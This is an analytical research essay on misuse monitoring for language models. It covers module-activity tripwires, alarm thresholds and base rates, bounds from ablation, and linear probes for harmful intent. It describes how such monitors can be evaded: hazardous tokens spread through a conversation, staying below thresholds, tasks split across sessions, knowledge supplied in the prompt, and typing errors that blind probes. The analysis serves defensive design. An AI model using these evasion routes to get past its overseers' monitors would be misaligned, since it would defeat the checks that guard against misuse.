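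| Gated agent in a grid | Scaled by a learned gate | Direct, when the outcome has a label | Low if the gate is accurate |

The last column is inferred, because none of the teams appears to have published module activity on ordinary text. The estimate for the virology model is the most reliable, because ablation hurt the model's performance on general text at least as much as on virology.

SGTM is less suited to an alarm than it seems, because setting the module to zero for a harmless passage also removes any gradient that could make it less active on such passages. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, English stories produced weaker gradients in the Spanish module, which is mildly encouraging, but the size of an update doesn't measure how much the module contributes.

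For GRAM, whether a module counts as active or quiet could depend on the measure. Scaling a module's output did not change performance on general text, so the average effect of ablating the module on that text must have been close to 0. Its contribution could still have been large, as with module C.

Only the agent's training rewarded quiet directly. Cloud and colleagues gave a simulated agent one module for walking to a diamond and another for walking to a ghost. The combined output was

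output = g · E₁(s) + (1 − g) · E₂(s)

where s is the state of the grid, E₁ is the diamond module and E₂ the ghost module. When the researchers knew which square the agent had reached, an extra term in the loss pushed g towards the matching module. They also tried each half of the method alone. With gradient routing but no learned gate, the modules specialized early in training and then, on average, lost that specialization. With a gate but no routing, they did not specialize reliably. This is the best evidence that a developer can train a gate to be informative, though it comes from a grid of 25 squares.

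### One token or a whole conversation

Each measure gives one number per token, and an alarm has to combine thousands of these numbers into one decision. Averaging them could hide genuine use, which may be brief. In the sample sentences from the GRAM models, ablation affected mainly a few technical words, though Roland and colleagues chose those sentences as illustrations.

Suppose a conversation has 2,000 tokens, scored on the earlier scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 6. Forty of them contain expert virology and score 9, and the others score 0.5. The mean is (40 × 9 + 1,960 × 0.5) / 2,000 = 0.67, so no alarm sounds. A school lesson on vaccines that scores 3 throughout looks more worrying, because its mean is more than four times as high.

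A running total is no better, because it grows with the length of the conversation. The hazardous conversation totals 1,340 and the lesson totals 6,000, but a 20,000-token session about spreadsheets, at 0.4 per token, totals 8,000.

The maximum gets all three right, with scores of 9, 3 and 0.4, but it is sensitive to stray readings. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above 6 by chance, about 2 per cent of harmless 2,000-token conversations will set off the alarm.

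A compromise from industrial quality control is to add up only the excess over some level k, and never let the sum fall below 0:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the score of token t. With k at 4, forty hazardous tokens in a row raise the sum to 200, a single stray token scoring 9 raises it to 5, and the school lesson leaves it at 0. An alarm at 50 would go off only in the first case. It would miss the same forty tokens if they were spread evenly through the conversation, because the sum would return to 0 after each one. A developer would probably want to combine this rule with a maximum at a higher threshold and some record that carries over from one conversation to the next.

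The developer must also decide whether to count the tokens the model reads or only those it writes. Someone who pastes in a virology paper and asks for the references in alphabetical order may activate the module without getting any help with virology. But ignoring the input would discard a warning that comes before the model has written anything.

### Rare misuse and common biology

The threshold depends on who is using the model. In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles a million conversations a day. Ten are attempts to misuse virology, 20,000 are about legitimate biology, and the rest are unrelated. The staff can review about 100 alarms a day.

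| Threshold | Misuse caught, of 10 | False alarms, biology | False alarms, other subjects | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 1,000 | 98 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 7% |

At a threshold of 6, only 5 per cent of the biology conversations set off a false alarm, but these conversations outnumber the real cases by more than 100 to 1. The staff can't keep up with the alarms, so the developer raises the threshold to 8. Even then, 90 of the 97 alarms are false.

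In general, if π is the share of conversations that are misuse, r the share of misuse that the alarm catches, and f the share of other conversations that set it off, then

share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In this example π is 0.00001. If r is 0.9, f would have to be about 9 in a million for half the alarms to be real. Absorption makes such a low f harder to achieve because it raises the scores of ordinary biology.

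Separate thresholds for different customers would help mainly with customers who don't need the module. An accounting firm has little reason to discuss viruses, so a threshold of 3 might produce few false alarms there, but GRAM also lets the developer switch the module off for that firm. An alarm is most useful for customers who need the module, such as the vaccine laboratory, where a low threshold would not help.

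Raising the threshold also makes it easier for someone to stay below it deliberately. A run that peaks at 7.5 triggers an alarm set at 6 but not one set at 8, and that run could still be harmful. Skill in the GRAM models rose steadily with a module's output, so a partly active module may already provide some of the skill.

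## The argument that a confined skill cannot run while its module is quiet

A tripwire on module activity is only useful if a model cannot use a confined skill while its module is quiet. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. The skill needs the module. With the module off, the model cannot do expert virology.
2. Nothing else can supply the skill during the run, whether another part of the network or the user's prompt.
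3. The measure registers every contribution that matters.
4. The weights are the ones that the developer audited.

If all four are true, any run that uses expert virology must use the module, and the measure must show it. So if a run uses expert virology while the measure shows the module as quiet, at least one of the four must be false.

### What an ablation test can show

Ablation experiments give fairly good evidence that the skill needs the module. In the best experiments so far, ablated models predict text in the removed field about as badly as models that never trained on it. But these results are averages over published text, and the premise has to hold for anything a user might ask. An ablated model that fails 99 out of 100 virology tasks would look well confined, even though a user may want help with the one task it can still do.

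Ablation also shows only what the existing layers do with the information that is left. Cloud and colleagues used a stricter test in their experiment with handwritten digits, training a separate decoder solely to rebuild the digits from the second half of the encoding. In the version with activation penalties, the decoder drew almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half must have held very little information about them.

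The nearest equivalent for a language model is to fine-tune the ablated model briefly and see how much of the skill returns. For an alarm on a model with fixed weights, though, information that the later layers can't use doesn't help a user either. The developer mainly needs people to try hard to get virology out of the ablated model. This is easier than testing the alarm because it doesn't require a threshold or a measure of activity.

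O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. Their prompts were designed to draw out the missing knowledge, and some included 16 worked examples. The filtered models resisted these prompts well, especially when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. An ablated model that resembles a filtered one might resist them equally well, but that is an inference from filtering to ablation.

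### Help from elsewhere in the network

A module could stay quiet because another part of the network does its work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it such redundancy.

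However, such a backup would also operate in the ablated model. If performance on virology collapses when the module is off, no backup made up for the loss on the tested requests. The Hydra effect is therefore a good reason not to infer confinement only from which parts are active, but it is a weaker objection to evidence from ablation.

A different module might also hold some of the skill. In GRAM, the modular pretraining method, all the modules learn from unlabeled text, so some virology could end up in the nuclear physics module. In a forum post about the method, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues report that modules unrelated to a text learned far less from it than the relevant one. A developer could check for this by testing virology with the virology module off and each of the other modules on, since a test with every module off would miss it.

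### How much a quiet module can change

The previous section described measures that miss contributions. Suppose the developer instead records the size of the vector that the module adds at each layer. We can then put a limit on what a quiet module does. The derivation is simple and is not a published result about tripwires.

Let hₖ be the contents of the residual stream after layer k, with one vector for every token so far. All the tokens have to be included because attention carries a contribution at one token to later ones. Let Bₖ be the whole of layer k with the module off, including the incoming vectors that it passes on, and let uₖ be what the module adds. Then

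hₖ = Bₖ(hₖ₋₁) + uₖ

The model's final output is a list of logits, one score for each possible next token, which it converts into probabilities. Let Tₖ be the calculation that turns hₖ into logits through the later layers with their modules off. Suppose that these layers amplify a change by at most Lₖ, so that for any x and y

‖Tₖ(x) − Tₖ(y)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖x − y‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. Now let oₖ be the output when the module is on up to layer k and off after it. With n layers, oₙ is the output of the complete model and o₀ is the output of the ablated model. The calculations for oₖ and oₖ₋₁ are the same until layer k, where only the first adds uₖ. Both then go through Tₖ, so

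‖oₖ − oₖ₋₁‖ ≤ Lₖ‖uₖ‖

Adding up these differences over all the layers gives

‖oₙ − o₀‖ ≤ L₁‖u₁‖ + L₂‖u₂‖ + … + Lₙ‖uₙ‖

Each uₖ comes from the run with the module on, which is the one the developer can observe. If every uₖ is small enough, the complete model can do little more than the ablated model.

For example, suppose the module in a three-layer model adds vectors of length 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and the later layers amplify these changes by factors of at most 20, 5 and 2, respectively. The logits then differ from those of the ablated model by at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4.

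An inequality from *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) relates changes in logits to changes in probabilities. The absolute changes in the next-token probabilities add up to at most twice the largest change in any logit. Half of that sum is the total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two models give to any set of next tokens. In the example, the total variation is at most 0.4, so a set of tokens with a 10 per cent chance in the ablated model could have up to a 50 per cent chance in the complete model. To lower the limit to 0.001, the contributions would have to be 400 times smaller.

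### Why the amplification may be too large

Lₖ is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a function can magnify a change in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) describes the standard way to bound a whole network, which is to multiply the bounds of its successive parts. The product grows quickly. If each of 40 layers could at most triple a change, the bound would be 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹. The true figure is probably much lower, since every layer is unlikely to magnify the same change as much as it can, but computing it exactly is impractical for a large network.

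Attention is worse. Kim and colleagues proved that its standard form has no finite bound on its sensitivity. An attention head outputs a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on products of their vectors. In the simplest case, each vector is a single number and the current token's number is 0, so every token gets equal weight. If that number changes slightly, the weights shift, and the average moves at a rate that depends on the variance of the numbers. Spreading the numbers ten times as widely makes the head about a hundred times as sensitive, and they can be spread without limit.

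Attention's amplification has a finite bound if the vectors stay within a limited range. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), that bound grows with the size of the vectors and the length of the text. Most transformers keep the vectors within a range by rescaling them before attention. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that the usual rescaling step can itself amplify changes without limit when the entries of a vector are nearly equal.

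Ordinary text is much less extreme. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derived a bound that grows with the square root of the number of tokens, but when it measured the sensitivity of attention on real text in two language models, BERT and GPT-2, the sensitivity grew only with the fourth root. For 10,000 tokens, the square root is 100 and the fourth root is 10. The researchers also constructed inputs that reached the square-root rate, but they fed these vectors directly to the attention layer, so a user typing a prompt may not be able to produce them. Still, an amplification estimated from ordinary text isn't guaranteed to hold when someone deliberately chooses text to exceed it.

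Researchers can train a model to have a small bound, but so far this makes the model much worse. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million weights on internet text. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21 per cent of the time, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With Lₖ that large, the module's contribution would have to be below 10⁻²⁶⁷ to keep the logits within 0.001, far smaller than any positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

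The same model was far more stable in practice than the bound suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. So the bound may be useless as a guarantee even when small contributions do have small effects. *Lipschitz Thinking*, which surveys ten years of work on networks with guarantees of this kind, found no transformer with guarantees comparable to those for convolutional networks, an older design used mainly for images.

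### Small differences add up

The developer can avoid these constants by running the model twice, once with the module on and once with it off, and comparing the two sets of probabilities. This requires a second forward pass, and the differences still accumulate over a long answer.

Suppose that, given the same preceding text, the next-token distributions of the complete and ablated models are always within 0.001 in total variation. We can then pair the models' random choices so that, while their answers still match, they choose different next tokens with a probability of at most 0.001. Over 500 tokens, the chance that the answers ever differ is at most 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39. If the ablated model had a 1 per cent chance of writing a usable virology protocol, the complete model could have a chance of up to about 40 per cent. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, the limit on the chance of differing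 is above 99 per cent, so it guarantees almost nothing.

This worst case requires all the small differences to favour the hazardous answer. That would be very unlikely if they were random errors, but training has shaped the virology module to make correct virology more likely, so its small contributions may well favour the same answer.

Adding up the ablation effect, ln p(on) − ln p(off), over all the tokens of an answer gives a better guarantee. The total is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the complete and ablated models give to the whole answer. If an alarm sounds whenever the total exceeds c, then any answer that gets through silently is at most eᶜ times as likely with the module on as with it off. Adding up all the harmful answers gives

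chance of a silent harmful answer ≤ eᶜ × chance that the ablated model writes a harmful answer

This derivation is also elementary, and it holds as long as the software samples from the same probabilities that it compares. When c is 3, the factor is about 20. If the ablated model would write a working protocol once in a million attempts, the complete model would do so without triggering an alarm at most about 20 times in a million.

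The difficulty is false alarms. On average, the total rises with the length of any answer the complete model writes, as long as the module has some effect on the answer. At 0.01 per token, a harmless biology lesson would reach 3 after 300 tokens. Raising c to 10 would allow a lesson of 1,000 tokens, but the factor would then be about 22,000. A user could also split a task across ten conversations and get the full allowance in each.

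All these comparisons are between two versions of the same weights, so if a customer fine-tunes the model, the old tests of the ablated model no longer apply. A developer can use a checksum, a short number computed from the weights, to confirm that the weights have not changed since the audit. After any deliberate change, however small, the developer needs to test the ablated model again.

### Knowledge in the prompt

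At best, these bounds limit what the model can do while the module is quiet to roughly what the ablated model could do with the same prompt. But the prompt may contain the knowledge that the ablated model lacks.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that any attempt to control a model by removing what it knows faces a problem, because a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, the model still has the features it needs for cats and zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and ask questions about it. A model that had never seen a tiger could learn the concept in the same way, so better removal would not help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers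 also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of this with their filtered models. They had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. In the closed-book test, the filtered models saw only the question and the possible answers. In the open-book test, they also saw an abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book test, so they could use knowledge they lacked when a passage supplied it.

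That result is solid, but the task was easy. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial after reading the abstract. Finding an answer in a paragraph takes much less skill than reading several papers and working out why an experiment keeps failing. It is unclear how much of that harder work an ablated model could do from supplied text. *Beyond Data Filtering* does not test its confined models for this weakness, but says they would probably share it with filtered ones.

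Supplying the knowledge in the prompt directly bypasses the restriction on an ablated model. It is less certain to get past a tripwire, because the module is still on. A virology abstract in the prompt resembles the text the module was trained on, so reading it may activate the module even if the model could answer without the module. The objection refutes the claim that using the skill must activate the module, but it doesn't show that the module would stay quiet. No published experiment seems to have measured this.

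The threat also depends partly on whether the person could use the text without the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a harmful passage is easy to find by searching, a model that repeats it adds little. This is a fair reply for simple facts, but it is weaker when someone can find a specialist paper and not understand it, since explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best.

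In the comments on the forum post about GRAM, a reader asked whether the method would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that supplying a field's knowledge in the prompt may take millions of tokens, and that the developer of a closed model could monitor this text and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. That would be sensible, but the protection would then come from monitoring the prompt rather than from the module being the only source of the skill.

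### Working out what is missing

A user may not need to supply much if the rest of the network can work out the answer from general biology. This is entanglement, which Roland and colleagues list first among the limitations of their method. They write that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a hazardous skill overlaps heavily with useful ones. The same problem arises in the tiger example, where removing stripes along with tigers would make it harder to define a tiger but would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

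An invented calculation shows how this could defeat confinement without any change to the module. Suppose a task has ten steps, eight of which need ordinary biology and two of which need advanced virology. The complete model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, so it completes the task 60 per cent of the time. The ablated model is just as good at the ordinary steps but gets each virology step right only 20 per cent of the time:

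0.95⁸ × 0.2² = 0.027

The model succeeds in about 3 per cent of attempts. If a later model reasons better and can work out each virology step 70 per cent of the time without its module, the success rate rises to 0.95⁸ × 0.7², or about 33 per cent. The later model is better at using the biology it was always supposed to have, and no virology has leaked into the rest of the network.

Some knowledge is much harder to reconstruct than this. General biology may suggest the likely result of an experiment, but somebody usually has to do the experiment to know. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models kept their general abilities but did badly on specialist questions, many of which depended on published findings. This suggests that confinement can work for a collection of particular facts, but it gives less reason to expect the same for procedures that combine common techniques.

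The existing tests would probably not reveal a model's ability to work things out. Measuring loss gives the model no time to reason through a problem. O'Brien and colleagues tested short answers from models that had not been trained as assistants. A better test would give the ablated model a difficult task, plenty of time and the general reference works a biology student might use.

A developer could respond by putting more biology in the module, so that the model has less to reason from outside it. But the module would then be active in a larger share of ordinary biology conversations. Making the module narrower reduces those false alarms but leaves more biology outside it. This tradeoff would remain even with a perfect measure and perfect training labels.

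A model that has to work out virology from first principles may at least need to write down more of its reasoning, where other monitors can read it. This check becomes less dependable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Why watch a module that could be switched off?

Most of the evidence that confinement works comes from ablation. If switching off the virology module removes expert virology, a developer can keep the module off by default and turn it on for vetted users. This policy needs no measure, threshold or staff to read alarms. It also prevents use of the module, whereas an alarm may report that use only after the user has the answer.

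Roland and colleagues propose this. In their forum post, they contrast it with access to whole models, where customers get either a model's full abilities or a generally weaker model. In their paper, they connect the idea to least privilege, the security principle that people should get only the permissions their work requires.

We can compare the policies using the earlier example of a million conversations a day, ten of which are attempts at misuse. Suppose 60 legitimate conversations need expert virology, and 50 of these come from vetted laboratories. One of the ten misuse attempts comes from a stolen laboratory account. The alarm threshold is set at 8, where the alarm caught 7 of the 10 attempts and gave 90 false alarms.

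| | Module off except for vetted users | Module on for everyone, with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts with the module available | 1 | 10 |
| Misuse attempts that raise no alarm while the module is available | 1 | 3 |
| Legitimate conversations that lose expert help | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms per day | 0 | 90 |

The numbers are invented, but the main difference doesn't depend on them. Ablation by default limits nine of the ten attempts to whatever the ablated model can do, while the alarm leaves the full skill available to all ten and has to catch each one. But ablation also denies ten legitimate users help that the alarm would have allowed. They might be students or independent researchers with good reasons to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

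Supplied knowledge and entanglement weaken both policies because they can make even the ablated model useful for misuse. Ablation mainly removes the uncertainty about measurement. The argument for an alarm therefore depends on cases where switching the module off has drawbacks that are too great, or where the user already has permission to use the module.

Cybersecurity may be an example of the first situation. Programmers need to know how attacks work to write secure software, so a default that removed this knowledge would affect many ordinary customers. A module for long-term planning, which Watts and Sokol would also watch, would be even harder to do without. Developers could turn some modules down instead of off, as Roland and colleagues suggest for customers who need partial access, but a weaker module would also help legitimate users less.

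The stolen laboratory account is an example of the second. Ablation does nothing here because the module has to be on. An alarm could add some protection, but the laboratory's legitimate work would set it off too. A record of when the module was active might be more useful than a threshold. The laboratory could compare the record with its schedule and investigate heavy use at night or by an employee who works on something else.

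O'Brien and colleagues mention another way to provide access, without a module. A developer could filter the hazardous knowledge out of the training data and put it in a database that the model can search only when it is working for a trusted user. The system could log every search, so the developer would know which documents the model had retrieved. But looking up a fact may be a poor substitute for having learned a field. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that even fine-tuning a model on a subject later may work less well than including the subject in pretraining, which is a reason to keep the knowledge in a module.

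The developer could also combine ablation with monitoring by switching the module off for most users and monitoring its activity for the few who have it on. In a design like GRAM, the software could also calculate the module's output for everyone else without adding it to the residual stream. Those users would get no help from the module, but its response to their requests could still serve as a warning. The module's later layers would no longer receive the contributions of its earlier ones, so the readings might differ from those of a fully active module. The developer would therefore have to set a separate alarm threshold for these users.

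## What a linear probe detects

The score of a linear probe at a given token is

score = w·h + b

where h is the vector of activations at one layer, w holds the probe's multipliers and b is a constant. In the earlier example w·h, the weighted sum of the activations, came to 3.6, so if b is −3 the score is 0.6.

### Fitting the multipliers

To fit the probe, the software first converts the score into a probability of misuse:

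p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢᶜᵒʳᵉ)

A score of 0.6 gives a misuse probability p of 65 per cent. The loss is −ln p (here 0.44) if a person has labelled the example as misuse, and −ln(1 − p) (here 1.04) if they have labelled it as harmless. The gradient of this loss with respect to w is (p − y)h, where y is 1 for misuse and 0 for harmless. Each training step therefore adds a little of the misuse examples' activations to w and subtracts a little of the harmless ones', giving most weight to the examples that the probe gets most wrong. The language model's own weights don't change.

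Any consistent difference between the two sets of examples can end up in w, even if it has nothing to do with misuse. If most of the misuse examples came from a forum where people write in lower case, the probe may partly detect lower case.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind fitted probes in this way to detect when users ask Gemini, Google's family of language models, for help with cyberattacks. The probes used activations from a middle layer and covered only the user's input.

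As with module activity, the developer has to combine the scores of many tokens. The simplest method is to average them. Another is to keep a moving average and use its highest value:

Mₜ = α · scoreₜ + (1 − α) · Mₜ₋₁

With α at 0.5 and M starting at 0, a single token that scores 9 raises M to 4.5, while three such tokens in a row raise it to 7.9. An attention probe learns how much weight each token should get. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is not strictly linear. It then takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

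A probe that monitors the answer has another problem, because a label usually applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open exactly like a harmless one, and the ordinary loss would push the probe's probability of harm there towards 50 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a loss that puts most weight on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score without a penalty.

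### One direction among thousands

Suppose h has only two entries, w is (3, 4) and b is −5. The activations (3, 1) score 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, and the activations (−1, 4) score −3 + 16 − 5 = 8. These points are 5 apart, but the probe can't distinguish them because the line between them is at right angles to w. Moving the same distance from (3, 1) in the direction of w gives (6, 5), which scores 33.

In general, the score changes by

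‖w‖ × ‖change in h‖ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the change and w. At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the score stays the same, however large the change. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in much of this research, h has 4,096 entries. The score depends on one direction, and the activations can vary in the other 4,095 without affecting it. If a change points in a random direction, typically only about 1/64 of its length lies along w.

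The later layers of the model receive all of h, so a change that doesn't affect the probe's score can still affect the answer. A module's contribution includes every entry of the vector that the module adds, but nothing from the rest of the network. If another component supplied the same virology information in the same form, the module's contribution would not include it, but a probe at a later layer would still give its usual score.

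### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that someone can read a property from the activations, but not that the model uses the property, or even that the activations represent it in any interesting sense.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked at the second of these problems. Researchers had found that probes could identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of the language model ELMo. But a probe might simply memorize which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag. The model couldn't have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

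| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorizing. This is a reason to keep probes simple, though even the linear probe memorized a good deal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in natural language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task only memorizes. That is a fair criticism of the test as a way to study grammar, but memorized vocabulary is what a developer should worry about in a misuse probe.

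To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from the text around them. They fitted a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property better than guessing. For one direction w, the removal is

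h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

In the two-entry example, (3, 1) becomes (1.44, −1.08), for which w·h′ is 0.

A probe of BERT could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. A probe identified parts of speech, in a coarse set of 12 classes, with 92 per cent accuracy. Removing that information reduced word accuracy from 94 to 62 per cent, while removing equally many random directions reduced it only to 90. Across six properties, a small sample, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to word prediction. They also suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, in which case it no longer needed the information by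 the layer where they removed it.

In one experiment, erasing part-of-speech information from a model meant removing 264 directions. A linear probe for two classes uses only one direction, w. If a model spreads information about misuse as widely, the probe captures only part of it, and a low score doesn't mean that the rest is absent.

Later work has refined the method and mostly confirmed the distinction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the original removal procedure was imprecise and that two newer procedures did better. In two of the paper's three tests of the original procedure, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could read many features of a puzzle from a reasoning model, but removing the probes' directions had about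 as much effect as removing random ones. Conversely, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, some middle-layer activations could change the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. An alarm based on a probe could therefore miss information that the model is using.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe closer to safety monitoring, one that distinguishes true from false statements using the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with about 9 billion weights. They told the model to answer falsely and divided its activations into 16,384 simpler patterns called features. They then listed the features most closely aligned with the probe and those that most affected the model's answer. The two lists overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing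 features on both lists changed up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features only on the probe's list and 1 per cent for random features.

The gap was smaller in a stricter test, where the team chose the features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half. In that test, the figures were 12, 8.5 and 1 per cent. The probe's own features clearly had some effect, but a feature's alignment with the probe was a poor guide to the size of its effect.

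A probe works as an alarm even if it responds to a trace of misuse that the model doesn't use, as long as misuse leaves that trace. It is hard to know when misuse will stop leaving it.

### Connected by training or by examples

The case for a module is that training makes the skill depend on it. A probe has no such link to misuse, because the developer chooses its weights w after the model has learned the skill, and the model's calculations don't depend on that choice. The evidence for the probe is that high scores coincided with misuse in the labelled examples.

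A developer can test whether the skill depends on the direction w by removing w during a run, much as one would ablate a module, and checking whether the skill disappears. The skill might well survive, given how many directions Elazar and colleagues had to remove. That would show that the model can use the skill without the pattern the probe measures, though the probe could still be useful as an alarm.

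The module has less of an advantage on harmless text, because the methods that confine a skill in language models do little to keep the module's activity low there. Fitting a probe uses harmless examples directly, and each one pushes w towards giving similar text a lower score. There is therefore a stronger reason to expect fewer missed detections from a module, although fitting a probe offers a more direct way to reduce false alarms.

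One could also combine the two by fitting a probe to the vector that the module adds. Training on the harmless examples might then keep the probe from firing when the module responds to school biology. Nobody appears to have tried this, and such a probe would still measure only one direction of the module's output.

### Purpose and vocabulary

A probe is also much easier to change than a module. If a developer discovers a new kind of misuse, they can add examples and fit a new w without retraining the language model. Changing what a module covers requires training the model itself further, and with the methods tested so far, that means pretraining. A probe may also need replacing after the model is fine-tuned. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning often puts an old probe out of alignment, though this is sometimes easy to repair.

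More importantly, a probe can target the purpose of a request. The vaccine laboratory and someone who has stolen its password would both activate the virology module, but a probe might distinguish them if their requests differ. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), linear probes predicted harmful intent before the model wrote anything. They scored above 0.9 on the ranking scale used earlier for RouteScan, including on held-out data.

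Probes that seem to detect intent are partly detecting vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a lower but still troublesome 29 to 42 per cent on a similar test, and found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another. In an example close to virology, the ordinary probes in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) flagged conversations about strategy in Plague Inc., a game in which players spread a disease. A probe that required evidence from a longer stretch of text made fewer such mistakes.

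A probe that mainly responds to words about disease offers little that a virology module wouldn't. Training on better examples can improve this. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on attacks and on harmless security requests, including questions about how past break-ins worked. On short prompts, their plain linear probe flagged 11 per cent of the harmless security requests and missed 14 per cent of the attacks. A cybersecurity module would probably be active for both kinds of request, so the probe's results are good evidence that a probe can detect something about purpose, at least when the purpose is visible in the request. Someone who misuses the laboratory's account and writes exactly as its staff do may leave nothing for a probe to detect.

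### Long prompts

The same Gemini probes did much worse on prompts longer than those in their training examples. Kramár and colleagues made each long test prompt by combining a request with the code of several software projects. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table also covers conversations of several turns, which were part of the training data in most cases.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
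|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The first two rows show the same weaknesses of averages and maximums as the earlier 2,000-token example, but on a much larger scale. A 100-token harmful request is about 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, while a harmless prompt of that length has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a high reading. The selected probe does reasonably well on long prompts but misses a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns. The figures in the last column are all multiples of 1/61, so they probably come from only 61 conversations and could easily be several points off.

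An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3 per cent of the long attacks, down from 87.9 per cent for the first version. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the attacks, but the first version had learned the wrong way to combine it. Training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive.

The best probes had an overall error rate comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash's and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using that full language model to judge each prompt. Using the probe for the clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8 per cent seemed to work best. The uncertainty ranges were wide, so the improvement over either one alone may be smaller than it appears.

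Even the selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of short prompts that had nothing to do with security. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day, as in the earlier example, would get about 7,000 false alarms daily, so a second check is almost necessary. Google now uses probes informed by this research in Gemini.

### Typing errors

Typing errors can hide a harmful request from a probe even when the model understands it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) fitted a linear probe to the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. They then added about three small mistakes to each test message, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. With the threshold set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, detection fell from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent, which means the share of harmful messages the probe missed rose more than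 fivefold.

The cause was a large but local change in the activations. At the mistyped token, the vector kept about the same length but turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. If a vector of length R turns by an angle θ, its end moves 2R sin(θ/2). At 50 degrees this is 0.85R, so the score could change by at most 0.85R‖w‖. About ten tokens later, the turn was less than 15 per cent as large. A probe that reads the last token is therefore vulnerable to errors near the end of the message.

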